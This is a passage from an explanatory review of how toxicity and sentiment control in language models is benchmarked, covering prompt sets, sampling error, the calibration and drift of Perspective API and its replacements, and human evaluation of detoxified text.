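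A year later Liu and colleagues tested PPLM with 25 continuations, nucleus sampling, a still larger GPT-2 and a retrained classifier to guide it. Its toxicity probability was 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for the uncontrolled model. The extra samples can't explain the whole rise from 17%, but the other changes were made together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

GPT-2's average maximum on non-toxic prompts, 0.51, is almost exactly at the toxicity threshold, so many prompts pass or fail by a small margin. If the maxima follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that Gehman and colleagues report, 0.22, a classifier that scored every text 0.05 lower would reduce the expected maximum by only 0.05 but the toxicity probability by about nine percentage points. Such shifts happen when Jigsaw retrains its scorer. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023 and found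 11,676 toxic ones where there had been 21,744 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

Length could raise or lower a text's score. A longer continuation has more room for an insult, but the classifier gives one score to the whole text, so one hostile sentence may count for less among twenty mild ones. *ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026), on steering a diffusion model towards a reference text, reports results for the small diffusion model MDLM at two lengths. With best-of-n at the same relative compute, the share of positive texts was 36.7% at 50 tokens and 23.0% at 512. The toxic share fell from 1.9% to 1.0%, a difference of only a few texts.

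A limit of 20 tokens usually cuts the text off in mid-sentence, and sometimes in mid-word. If the cut falls inside "assassin", the classifier may receive "ass" and give too high a toxicity score. A cut after "he called her a stupid" may just as easily make the score too low by removing the noun that would have raised it. A control method that changes sentence length also changes where the cuts fall, so these errors may not cancel out when comparing two methods.

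### Sentiment prompts

Liu and colleagues built the best-known sentiment test in a different way, by letting the base model sort the prompts. They collected 100,000 prompts from OpenWebText, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and labelled the continuations positive or negative with a classifier trained on film reviews. They then kept three sets:

- 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations were positive
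- 2,500 negative prompts, for which none were
- 2,500 positive prompts, for which 24 or 25 were

A prompt counts as "neutral" here if its continuations are balanced between positive and negative, even if none of them is neutral in tone. The labels also apply only to GPT-2 Large. Another base model may write mostly positive continuations for the same prompts, so its uncontrolled score has to appear next to the controlled one.

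The reported score is the average percentage of positive continuations. When the target was positive, DExperts reached 94% on neutral prompts and 36% on negative ones. The positive expert without the base model reached only 80% on neutral prompts but 44% on negative ones, the best result of any method on negative prompts. Liu and colleagues found that this model turned nearly every text towards films. A classifier trained on reviews still scores such text as positive, but a reader who had started a sentence about local politics would not consider it a good continuation.

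GPT-2 scores 50.02% and 0.00%. The selection rule guarantees these results if they were computed on the same continuations used to sort the prompts. New continuations would probably score above zero on the negative set. A prompt with a true positive rate of 5% has a 28% chance of producing no positive text in 25 tries, so some prompts in that set are less negative than they look. A small part of every method's gain on the negative set may therefore come from how the prompts were selected.

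In film-review completion, a model continues the first 64 tokens of an IMDB review. This avoids the mismatch between web text and a review classifier, but the prompts already carry much of the sentiment. If the classifier scores the prompt and continuation together, a negative 64-token prompt can outweigh a positive 48-token continuation, so a method may get a low score for a continuation that has the intended sentiment. If the classifier scores only the continuation, the model can score well by ignoring the prompt.

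### Fifteen short openings

Papers on diffusion language models mostly use a much smaller test. The test comes from Dathathri and colleagues, who tested the classifier-guided version of PPLM on 15 openings such as "Once upon a time", "The book", "The chicken" and "The lake". *SSD-LM* (2022), which introduced an early diffusion model for general text, generated 20 continuations of each opening for each of two sentiments, or 600 texts. Singhal and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Avrahami and Nachmani used the same 15 openings with 20 continuations each, or 300 texts per attribute.

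The openings have almost no content, so any sentiment or abuse in the text comes from the model and the control method. The set also takes little time to run, which matters for slow models. The model in *SSD-LM* needed 25 seconds to generate a block of 25 tokens. At that speed, generating 300 two-block texts one after another takes about four hours. Generating 25 one-block continuations for each of 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts would take 72 days.

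But 300 texts is a small sample for measuring a rare attribute. Singhal and colleagues report a base toxicity rate of 0.3% for MDLM, which corresponds to one text in 300. If the true rate is 0.3%, a fresh run of the same size has a 41% chance of containing no toxic text. Claims that a method raises toxicity by some multiple of the base rate are therefore much less reliable than the toxicity rate measured with control applied.

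### Sampling error

If n texts are independent and a share p of them has the attribute, the standard error of the measured share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 150 texts at a rate of 0.40, the standard error is √(0.24 / 150) = 0.04, or four percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 32% to 48%. With 1,500 texts, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. When two methods are each scored on their own independent texts, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one method, so with 150 texts per method, a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

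Texts that share a prompt are not independent. "The chicken" may tend towards recipes and "Once upon a time" towards happy endings, so once we know that one continuation is positive, the next one from the same opening is more likely to be positive too. Let ρ be the correlation between two such texts and m the number of texts per prompt. The variance is then larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,500 texts from 15 openings, 100 from each, and a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the texts contain as much information as 138 independent ones. The standard error is 4.2 points instead of 1.3. Sampling more texts from the same 15 openings hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of 4.0 points. If the opening fully determines the outcome, there are effectively only 15 observations and the error is 12.6 points. Particle methods can add further dependence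 if they return several texts from one run, since these may be copies of a single ancestor.

The extra error matters for claims about openings in general, but not for claims about only these 15. It also shrinks when two methods run on the same openings, because an opening that favours positive text helps both. Even so, a method may suit these openings unusually well, and repeated runs don't reveal that. Avrahami and Nachmani report a sentiment score of 65.2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three random seeds, and *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* averages its toxicity rates over 10 repetitions. Unless the openings change between runs, such figures show only how much the sampling varies.

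RealToxicityPrompts largely avoids the problem because it has many prompts and each yields a single pass-or-fail result. Liu and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 12.8% for DExperts on 10,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. For estimating how a method behaves on new prompts, one more text from a new prompt is nearly always more useful than one more from an old prompt.

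### CoDI-Eval

In all of these tests, the model continues an unfinished text, which suits base models. Users of instruction-tuned models instead state what they want. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoDI-Eval, a benchmark that gives the control requirements as instructions.

The sentiment test uses 1,000 instructions, selected from those GPT-3.5-turbo produced by expanding and rephrasing 20 handwritten ones. The targets are positive, negative, neutral and six basic emotions such as happiness. Classifiers check whether each response matches its target.

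For toxicity, Chen and colleagues took 203 openings that score below 0.5 from the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, which contains prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model Gehman and colleagues compared. Harmless-looking challenge prompts often end with an opening quotation mark or words like "full of". Chen and colleagues combined each opening with 20 differently worded requests to continue it. A model passes on an opening only if none of its 20 continuations scores above 0.5.

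This rule is as strict as the maximum over 25 samples, and scores under it differ widely between models. In results from around January 2024, GPT-4 passed on 93.6% of the openings, Llama 2 70B Chat on 83.7%, and Vicuna-13B, an open model tuned on chatbot conversations, on 20.2%. If all openings were equally risky, these scores would mean that 0.3% of GPT-4's continuations were toxic and 7.7% of Vicuna's. Reading Vicuna's 20.2% as meaning that four in five of its continuations were toxic would overstate the rate by a factor of about ten.

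The same models scored much closer together on sentiment, with 91.6% for GPT-4 and 84.8% for Vicuna. GPT-4 also had little room to score higher, because the classifier and human readers agreed on only 94.5% of the responses in a small check. A model that always expressed the right emotion could still lose several points to the classifier's mistakes.

A refusal such as "I can't continue this text" passes the toxicity test because it contains no abuse, so a model that declines all 4,060 requests would score 100%. The base models used in the older tests rarely refuse, but instruction-tuned models do, so a low toxicity score for them can mean either that the model continued the text harmlessly or that it refused.

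### Do the tests still separate models?

HELM, Stanford University's benchmark suite, used a version of RealToxicityPrompts with 1,000 prompts and five continuations each. Its main metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier flags. This share doesn't grow with the number of samples. By April 2023 HELM covered 37 models, and many were hard to tell apart. In the rescored results of Pozzobon and colleagues, the toxic fraction was 8.3% for the model in 17th place and 10.1% for the model in 34th. With 5,000 texts per model, each figure has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, so a difference of a few places could easily be due to chance.

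*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, January 2026) reports more recent scores for seven open models on the toxic and non-toxic prompts of DecodingTrust, a test suite from 2023. The table shows the expected maximum toxicity, followed by the toxicity probability, for two models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
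|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84, 98.8% | 0.35, 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.56, 62.8% | 0.22, 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86, 99.5% | 0.35, 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66, 79.3% | 0.19, 4.7% |

The toxicity probability of 0.63 is probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which is the original definition. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an average toxicity score, but an average can't be higher than the expected maximum, which is 0.56 here.

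The tests clearly separate tuned models from untuned ones but are less able to separate models within each group. On toxic prompts, the four base models with seven or eight billion parameters all score between 95.6% and 99.5%, too close to the maximum to rank. On non-toxic prompts, the two tuned models both score near the minimum. Llama has the lower toxicity probability and Mistral has the lower expected maximum toxicity, so their ranking depends on the metric. The tuned models differ widely only on toxic prompts.

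The seven models came out between 2022 and 2024, and their scores are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026. By early 2024, strong models were already close to a perfect score on CoDI-Eval's toxicity test. GPT-4 passed on 190 of the 203 openings and GPT-4-turbo on 191, leaving only 12 on which a later model could improve on GPT-4-turbo.

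## What do the toxicity and sentiment classifiers measure?

Every result in these benchmarks starts as a score that a classifier gives to a text. To interpret the scores, we need to know what the classifier's makers meant to measure, which examples it was trained on, and whether its scale has changed. Perspective API set the standard for measuring toxicity, and its developer, Jigsaw, published more about it than is usual for a commercial tool.

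### How Jigsaw built Perspective API

The tool grew out of research on Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd-workers label more than 100,000 comments for personal attacks, trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on 63 million comments. The classifier was about as accurate as the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and public code to reconstruct how Perspective API was developed. Crowd-workers rated single comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. At least ten people rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers also marked features such as insults and threats, which became separate scores, but research on language models mostly uses the main toxicity score.

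Jigsaw trained a second family of models on comments that moderators at the *New York Times* had reviewed. One predicts whether the newspaper would reject a comment, and others score how incoherent or unsubstantial it is. A polite but rambling comment can do badly on these scores, so they measure how well a comment fits an editor's idea of good discussion, not only whether it is abusive.

The software also changed. Early work treated a comment as an unordered set of words, and later versions fed numerical representations of word meanings into a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual successor that processes text byte by byte, which helps with disguised spellings such as "@" for "a". Its training data consisted of 38 million labelled records, most of them English. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten newly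 added languages only and kept English on the older model.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit the published documentation did not mention. A continuation of 20 tokens fits within that limit. At about four characters per token, a text of 512 tokens is about four times the limit, so an insult near the end would not affect the score.

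### Rude, or likely to drive people away?

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, were broader and asked for comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

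Between friends, "Budge up, you daft old git" is rude, but nobody would leave the conversation over it. "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains no rude words but could drive its target away. The labeling instructions cover both comments. The public definition excludes the first and perhaps the second, depending on how one reads "unreasonable". Hartmann and colleagues object that Perspective API was therefore trained on labels that do not match the definition its users read. When a paper reports that a control method reduced toxicity, the safest interpretation is that crowd-workers like Jigsaw's would find less of the text rude or off-putting.

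It is doubtful that toxicity makes people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity seems to hold some readers' attention. Also, a model's continuation of "The chicken" is not part of a discussion that a reader could leave.

One might expect years of use to have settled whether the instrument works. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 83 tested Perspective API as a classifier, 50 used it to study online discussion and 18 criticised it; the rest filtered training data or evaluated language models with it. But the 83 tests establish less than their number suggests. Some compared its scores with labels for a different concept, such as hate speech, and so measured only how far the two concepts overlap. Where the labels were for toxicity, they usually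 came from the same annotation scheme as the training data, so good agreement showed that the classifier had learned the scheme, whatever the scheme's merits. Away from its own concept, the tool could do badly. In one study that the review cites, its scores on tweets by members of the US Congress reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility, whatever the threshold. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found; 1 is perfect.)

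### What a score of 0.7 means

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that toxicity scores are calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is more severely toxic. A plain "you idiot" can therefore score higher than a carefully worded threat.

The "probability" that a comment is toxic can mean two things. According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.8 means eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Others treat the score as the chance that the comment belongs to a toxic class. Suppose six in ten readers would reliably object to a joke. Its ideal score is 0.6 under the first meaning and, if a majority vote decides the class, close to 1 under the second.

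Calibration also depends on the collection of texts. When a classifier is calibrated on a collection, 70% of the texts it scores 0.7 there are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance that no real corpus has. The scores may therefore be good probabilities for that collection but poor ones elsewhere.

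Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Let s be the score and π the share of toxic text in the new corpus. On the balanced collection, a text with score s is s / (1 − s) times as likely to be toxic as not. If toxic and non-toxic texts each look the same in the new corpus and only their proportions differ, the probability becomes

P(toxic | s) = s·π / ( s·π + (1 − s)(1 − π) )

For s = 0.7 and π = 0.01, this is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.297), or 2.3%.

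| Score | 50% of texts toxic | 4.3% toxic | 1% toxic | 0.6% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 29% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 82% | 50% | 37% |

Welbl and colleagues report that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training corpus and 0.6% of those in C4, a filtered collection of web pages, score at least 0.5 on Perspective API. Because these percentages rely on the classifier's own scores, they are only a rough guide to the true shares of toxic documents.

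Control changes π, and therefore what a score means. If a detoxification method cuts a model's toxic text from 4.3% to 0.6%, the chance that a continuation scoring 0.9 is toxic falls from 29% to 5%. Most of the remaining high scores would be false alarms, so further reductions in high scores would be weak evidence of less abuse.

The formula assumes a lot. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) instead checked the scores against human judgments in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates before the United Kingdom's 2017 election, drew 1,000 of them evenly across the range of scores and had five trained annotators judge each one. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that a majority called the tweet toxic was only 0.2. The formula would give that result if about 10% of all the tweets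 were toxic. The real share was probably well below that, because the annotators each found between 12 and 103 toxic tweets in a sample with as many high scores as low ones. With the real share, the formula would probably have given a probability below 0.2, which corrects the score in the right direction but too far. The annotators may also have had a stricter idea of toxicity than Jigsaw's crowd-workers, and their counts show that they differed widely among themselves.

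The order of the scores was much more reliable than their values. A toxic tweet outscored a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. This suits metrics that use only the order, but expected maximum toxicity averages the scores themselves, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.1. Under the formula, in a corpus where 1% of the text is toxic, the first fall corresponds to a drop of six percentage points in the probability of toxicity, and the second to a drop of 0.3 percentage points.

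The scale also affects steering. With the logarithm of the score as reward and λ = 1, the probability of a text scored 0.9 rises by a factor of 1.8 relative to one scored 0.5. Correcting the scores for a corpus with 1% toxic text raises that factor to 8.3, which makes control much stronger. Using the log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), as the reward avoids this problem. A change in π adds the same constant to every text's log-odds, and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

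Moderators mostly need a stable threshold. Vidgen and colleagues understood Jigsaw's calibration as mainly a way to keep 0.8 useful as a threshold when the model changed, though Jigsaw never published the details. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that German text scores higher than its English translation. They give the recommended threshold as 0.7 and write that the score has no meaning in absolute terms. Jigsaw told VentureBeat in *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* that most users choose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5, the point at which the classifier is least certain. The choice of threshold can obscure a small effect. In Vidgen and colleagues' data, one candidate received ten toxic tweets at a threshold of 0.7 and two at 0.8.

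### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded insults change. But it published no changelog and gave users no way to stay on an earlier version, and researchers kept comparing new scores with old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts and report that the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, although their own counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Gehman and colleagues had originally included 25,000 sentences from the top quarter of the scale. After rescoring, that quarter contained 5,228.

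The change also reordered the 37 models in HELM. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, and 24 places in the ranking changed as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Sampling error cannot explain these shifts, because the texts were the same as before. The scores of models recently added to HELM did not change, so the old ranking had partly reflected when each model was tested.

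Research on control methods had the same problem. A detoxification method called UDDIA was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, next to baseline scores copied from an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues. Within months, the same UDDIA texts scored 23.6%. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the baselines too, UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had at publication. The drift also affects the prompts. Many prompts labeled "toxic" in 2020 would no longer count as toxic, so if researchers keep those labels but score new continuations, the model looks safer than it would if both were scored on the same day.

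Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set of texts with each addition. If the control set's scores change, the older models' texts need rescoring too.

### The closure and what should come next

That remedy will stop working when Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the API because demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with migration. From January, anyone with a new control method will have to use a different classifier. They will be able to compare their method fairly with an older one only if the older method's developers released their generated texts or others can produce them again.

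Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used the service to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets on six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat, and archived the scores. The archive includes record identifiers but not the texts, which remain in the original datasets. Because the service does not report its model version, the archive gives the date of each query instead. Other classifiers can be compared against these fixed scores, but the archive can't provide scores for newly generated text.

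They also set out ten requirements for a successor, the first five technical and the rest about governance.

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give every release a citable version |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
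| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report it separately |
| Independence | Be open-source, belong to no vendor and stay separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and annotation scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
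| Accountability | Undergo continuous independent audits, with findings and fixes made public |
| Sustainability | Spread its funding so that no single funder's exit can end it |

Some of these conflict. Accounting for who is speaking and publishing details about annotators both require holding more personal data. This is easier for generated text, because the relevant context is often just the prompt, which researchers already have. Hartmann and colleagues also know of no lasting way to fund a tool that needs revalidating as language changes.

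### The available replacements

Many control experiments did not rely on Perspective API. Several of the diffusion experiments took their reward from an open classifier by Logacheva and colleagues, a version of the pretrained language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on English comments from three public Jigsaw competitions. Anyone can download the classifier, and a saved copy will keep giving the same scores. But because it was trained on Jigsaw's labels, its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity as Perspective API's.

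Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from the same three competitions. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. One of the competitions used comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform. According to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, the label for each of these comments is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. This label nearly meets the uncertainty requirement if the developer trains on the fraction and doesn't round it to yes or no.

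Detoxify's multilingual model covers seven languages, and Perspective API covers eighteen. Covering a language does not necessarily mean that its speakers labelled the training data. Lees and colleagues report that the organisers of Jigsaw's multilingual competition provided only English training data, which many entrants translated. A classifier trained on these translations scores Turkish text by what English-language annotators found rude.

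Some tools are designed to measure severity. Celadon, a small open model described in Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, rates each category of toxicity from 0 to 3. By default, the scorer flags a text if any category reaches 2 or if the total reaches 5, so several mild problems can together trigger a flag.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. According to Hartmann and colleagues, using it brings back the old dependence, because the model behind the endpoint's "latest" label may change. The endpoint's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warns users not to interpret the scores as probabilities. Averages of these scores are even harder to interpret than expected maximum toxicity.

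Guard models work differently. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that read a written policy together with the text and then judge whether the text breaks it. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No", and the logits z of the two answers give a score:

score = exp(z_yes) / ( exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) )

A researcher can write the guard model's policy to fit the experiment and include the prompt, so the model can recognise "and their children are no better" as a continuation of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the policy now defines toxicity, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Two papers that use the same guard model with different policies therefore measure toxicity differently. Guard models also have billions of parameters, compared with about 125 million for the RoBERTa classifier.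 That is manageable for judging a few hundred finished texts, but it takes a lot of compute in a particle method that calls its classifier 6,400 times in one run.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid enough to meet their requirements. For new work they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. A downloadable model solves the reproducibility problem, and researchers can work on validity as Vidgen and colleagues did, by having people label a sample of the texts and fitting the classifier's scores to those labels.

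### What sentiment classifiers learn

Sentiment classifiers have attracted less criticism, but the same questions apply to them. Many were trained on film reviews because the reviewers' own ratings serve as free labels. Maas and colleagues built the standard IMDB collection in 2011 from 50,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. They counted ratings of 7 or more out of 10 as positive and 4 or less as negative, and left out reviews with ratings in between.

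The rating records what the writer thought of the film, which may differ from the sentiment of the text. A nine-star review may spend three paragraphs on a murder, and a four-star review may be affectionate. The label also applies to the whole review, so "The acting is wooden" counts as positive training text if the reviewer loved the film anyway. The classifier then scores continuations of 20 or 50 tokens, which are too short for such mismatches to average out.

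The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues published in 2013, measures readers' impressions instead. They split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into phrases and had three crowd-workers rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. A classifier trained on these ratings can learn that "not" reverses "good", and its training texts are as short as most generated continuations. The popular two-class version, SST-2, also drops the neutral sentences, leaving 9,613.

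Without a neutral class, a classifier has to put bland text on one side or the other. Let p₊, p₀ and p₋ be the probabilities that a reader would call a text positive, neutral or negative. A perfect two-class classifier would return

p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

Suppose that "The train leaves at nine" has probabilities of 0.05 positive, 0.94 neutral and 0.01 negative, and "I loved it, though the ending drags" has 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. A two-class score, which divides the positive probability by the sum of the positive and negative ones, is 0.83 for the first sentence and 0.78 for the second, so the neutral sentence scores higher than the praise. Real two-class classifiers are less predictable on neutral text, because their training data included few examples of it and did not teach them how to score it. A control method that raises such a score may have made the text more positive, or it may only have removed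 what little complaint remained.

Classifiers for tweets usually have the third class, neutral. The best-known is a RoBERTa model trained further on tweets and then tuned on tweets labelled negative, neutral or positive. It gives the timetable a positive score of 0.05 and the praise 0.70, which is closer to what a person asking for positive text would want. The number of classes also changes the starting point. A base model that writes mostly bland text might be rated positive half the time with two classes, but with three, most of its text is neutral and the positive share starts low. A rise to 60% positive is therefore a much larger gain with three classes than with two.

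The balance of the training data also matters for sentiment, but less than for toxicity, because positive text is not rare. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and only 30% of the new texts are positive, a score of 0.7 means a 50% probability that a text is positive.

A single score cannot represent mixed feelings. "The food was cold but the staff were lovely" may score 0.5, but so may a sentence that expresses no feeling or one that the classifier cannot interpret. Sentiment also has a target. "Thank goodness that dreadful café has closed" expresses relief at the closure but dislike of the café. A 2014 SemEval shared task dealt with both problems by labelling each aspect of a restaurant or laptop review, such as the food or the staff, separately as positive, negative, neutral or "conflict". The control benchmarks score the text as a whole. A model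 asked for a positive continuation of "The soup arrived" could therefore succeed with "cold, but what a wonderful evening with wonderful friends", even though its only comment on the soup is negative.

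## Do human readers agree that the controlled text has improved?

By 2021 several detoxification methods could bring automatic toxicity scores close to zero. Welbl and colleagues asked whether people reading the text would notice. They used three methods to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The first was to retrain the model without the documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API; the strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second was to draw up to four continuations and return the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third was PPLM. Together, the three methods cut the toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

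For the human test, the researchers prepared 300 continuations per setting, each at most 100 tokens long and ending at a full stop. At least three people from a pool of 49 read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether it added to the prompt's toxicity. After "Poor people don't deserve to live", for example, the guidelines count "in nice houses" as toxic but not "in squalor". Because high toxicity scores are rare in detoxified text, the researchers over-sampled continuations with high scores and later weighted the ratings to compensate. A continuation's human score is the share of raters who called it toxic or very toxic, excluding the "not sure" answers, which made up about 1%.

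Human raters and the Perspective classifier agreed on average. Settings with lower Perspective scores nearly always received lower toxicity scores from people too, so the methods removed text that readers find toxic.

Perspective and the raters agreed much less about the individual texts that still scored high. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, raters called far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the methods became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. The evidence is thin for all three methods combined, because only three sampled continuations scored that high. The rank correlation between Perspective and the raters (1 means they put the texts in the same order, 0 that their orders are unrelated) fell from 0.49 for the base model to 0.30 after the strictest training filter and 0.17 once the output filter was added, but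 it returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added as well.

Mentions of minority groups were prominent among the flagged texts. Of the base model's continuations scoring above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. After the strictest training filter, 30.2% of flagged texts contained it. The share would have grown this much even if the number of flagged texts containing the word had stayed the same, provided the total number of flagged texts fell to about a seventh. One of the researchers read a random sample of 50 flagged texts containing the word and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

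### Why success makes the flags less reliable

By Bayes' rule, a text that a classifier scores high for toxicity or flags as toxic is less likely to be toxic when toxic text is rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The table shows the results for 1,000 texts as a detoxification method improves.

| Texts that are really toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | All flagged texts | Share of flags that are right |
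|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82% |
| 1% | 8 | 19.8 | 27.8 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4% |

In the first row, 100 texts are toxic, and the classifier correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 18 (2%) of the other 900. Cutting real toxicity to 1% reduces the correct flags from 80 to 8, but the false ones rise slightly, from 18 to about 20, because there are more harmless texts to misclassify.

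Both of Welbl and colleagues' findings fit this arithmetic. The flagged share falls along with real toxicity, and yet most of what remains flagged is harmless. The automatic score also understates the first improvement, since toxicity falls tenfold and the flagged share only by a factor of 3.5. It then almost stops responding. A further tenfold reduction moves the flagged share from 2.8% to 2.1%, and a method that merely avoided harmless texts of the kind the classifier misjudges could match that without removing any abuse. (The calculation holds the two error rates fixed. In practice control changes what the model writes about, and the error rates can change with it.)

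### How far the raters agree with one another

The human scores have errors of their own. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

where chance means shuffling all the ratings among the texts. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than shuffled ratings would. For the base model's text alpha was 0.49, and across all the models it was 0.48. If a fifth of all ratings are "toxic", two shuffled ratings differ 32% of the time, so an alpha of 0.49 means that two people reading the same text differ about 16% of the time. That sounds tolerable until one recalls that only a fifth of the ratings are "toxic" in the first place.

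Much of the disagreement came from the definition of toxicity rather than from careless rating. Welbl and colleagues list cases that their guidelines left open: neutral reports of crime or war, sarcasm, rudeness towards Nazis, sexual health advice, and slurs that some groups have reclaimed, when the "author" is a machine that belongs to no group. The guidelines also left open how to rate abuse that is quoted in order to reject it. The diffusion method of Lee and colleagues often detoxified a sentence by completing it as a quotation, so it moved text into a category on which raters disagreed. More raters would make the average more precise in such cases but would not show which reading is right.

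### Whose language the model loses

The strictest training filter raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average loss per token to about the level of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.17 (7%) on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 (34%) on those most likely to be. Yet raters found the detoxified text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt as before, with no difference above four percentage points. The raters judged only text that the model generated, whereas loss also covers text that it has become worse at predicting.

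Filtering raised the model's loss more for text about or by some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412; after filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans but had the largest increase of any ethnic group tested. Tweets in African-American English already had a loss of 5.53, against 4.77 for tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Small gaps in loss wouldn't have shown that the methods were unbiased either, since filtering finished output can raise the loss only by a limited amount, however biased the filter is.

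Human raters and the classifier also disagreed about dialect. When the prompts were tweets, the filtered model's toxicity probability, as measured by the classifier, was 22% for African-American English and 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. This difference is in the opposite direction and well within the standard errors. With 100 texts per setting, the human evaluation could still have missed a real difference of several points.

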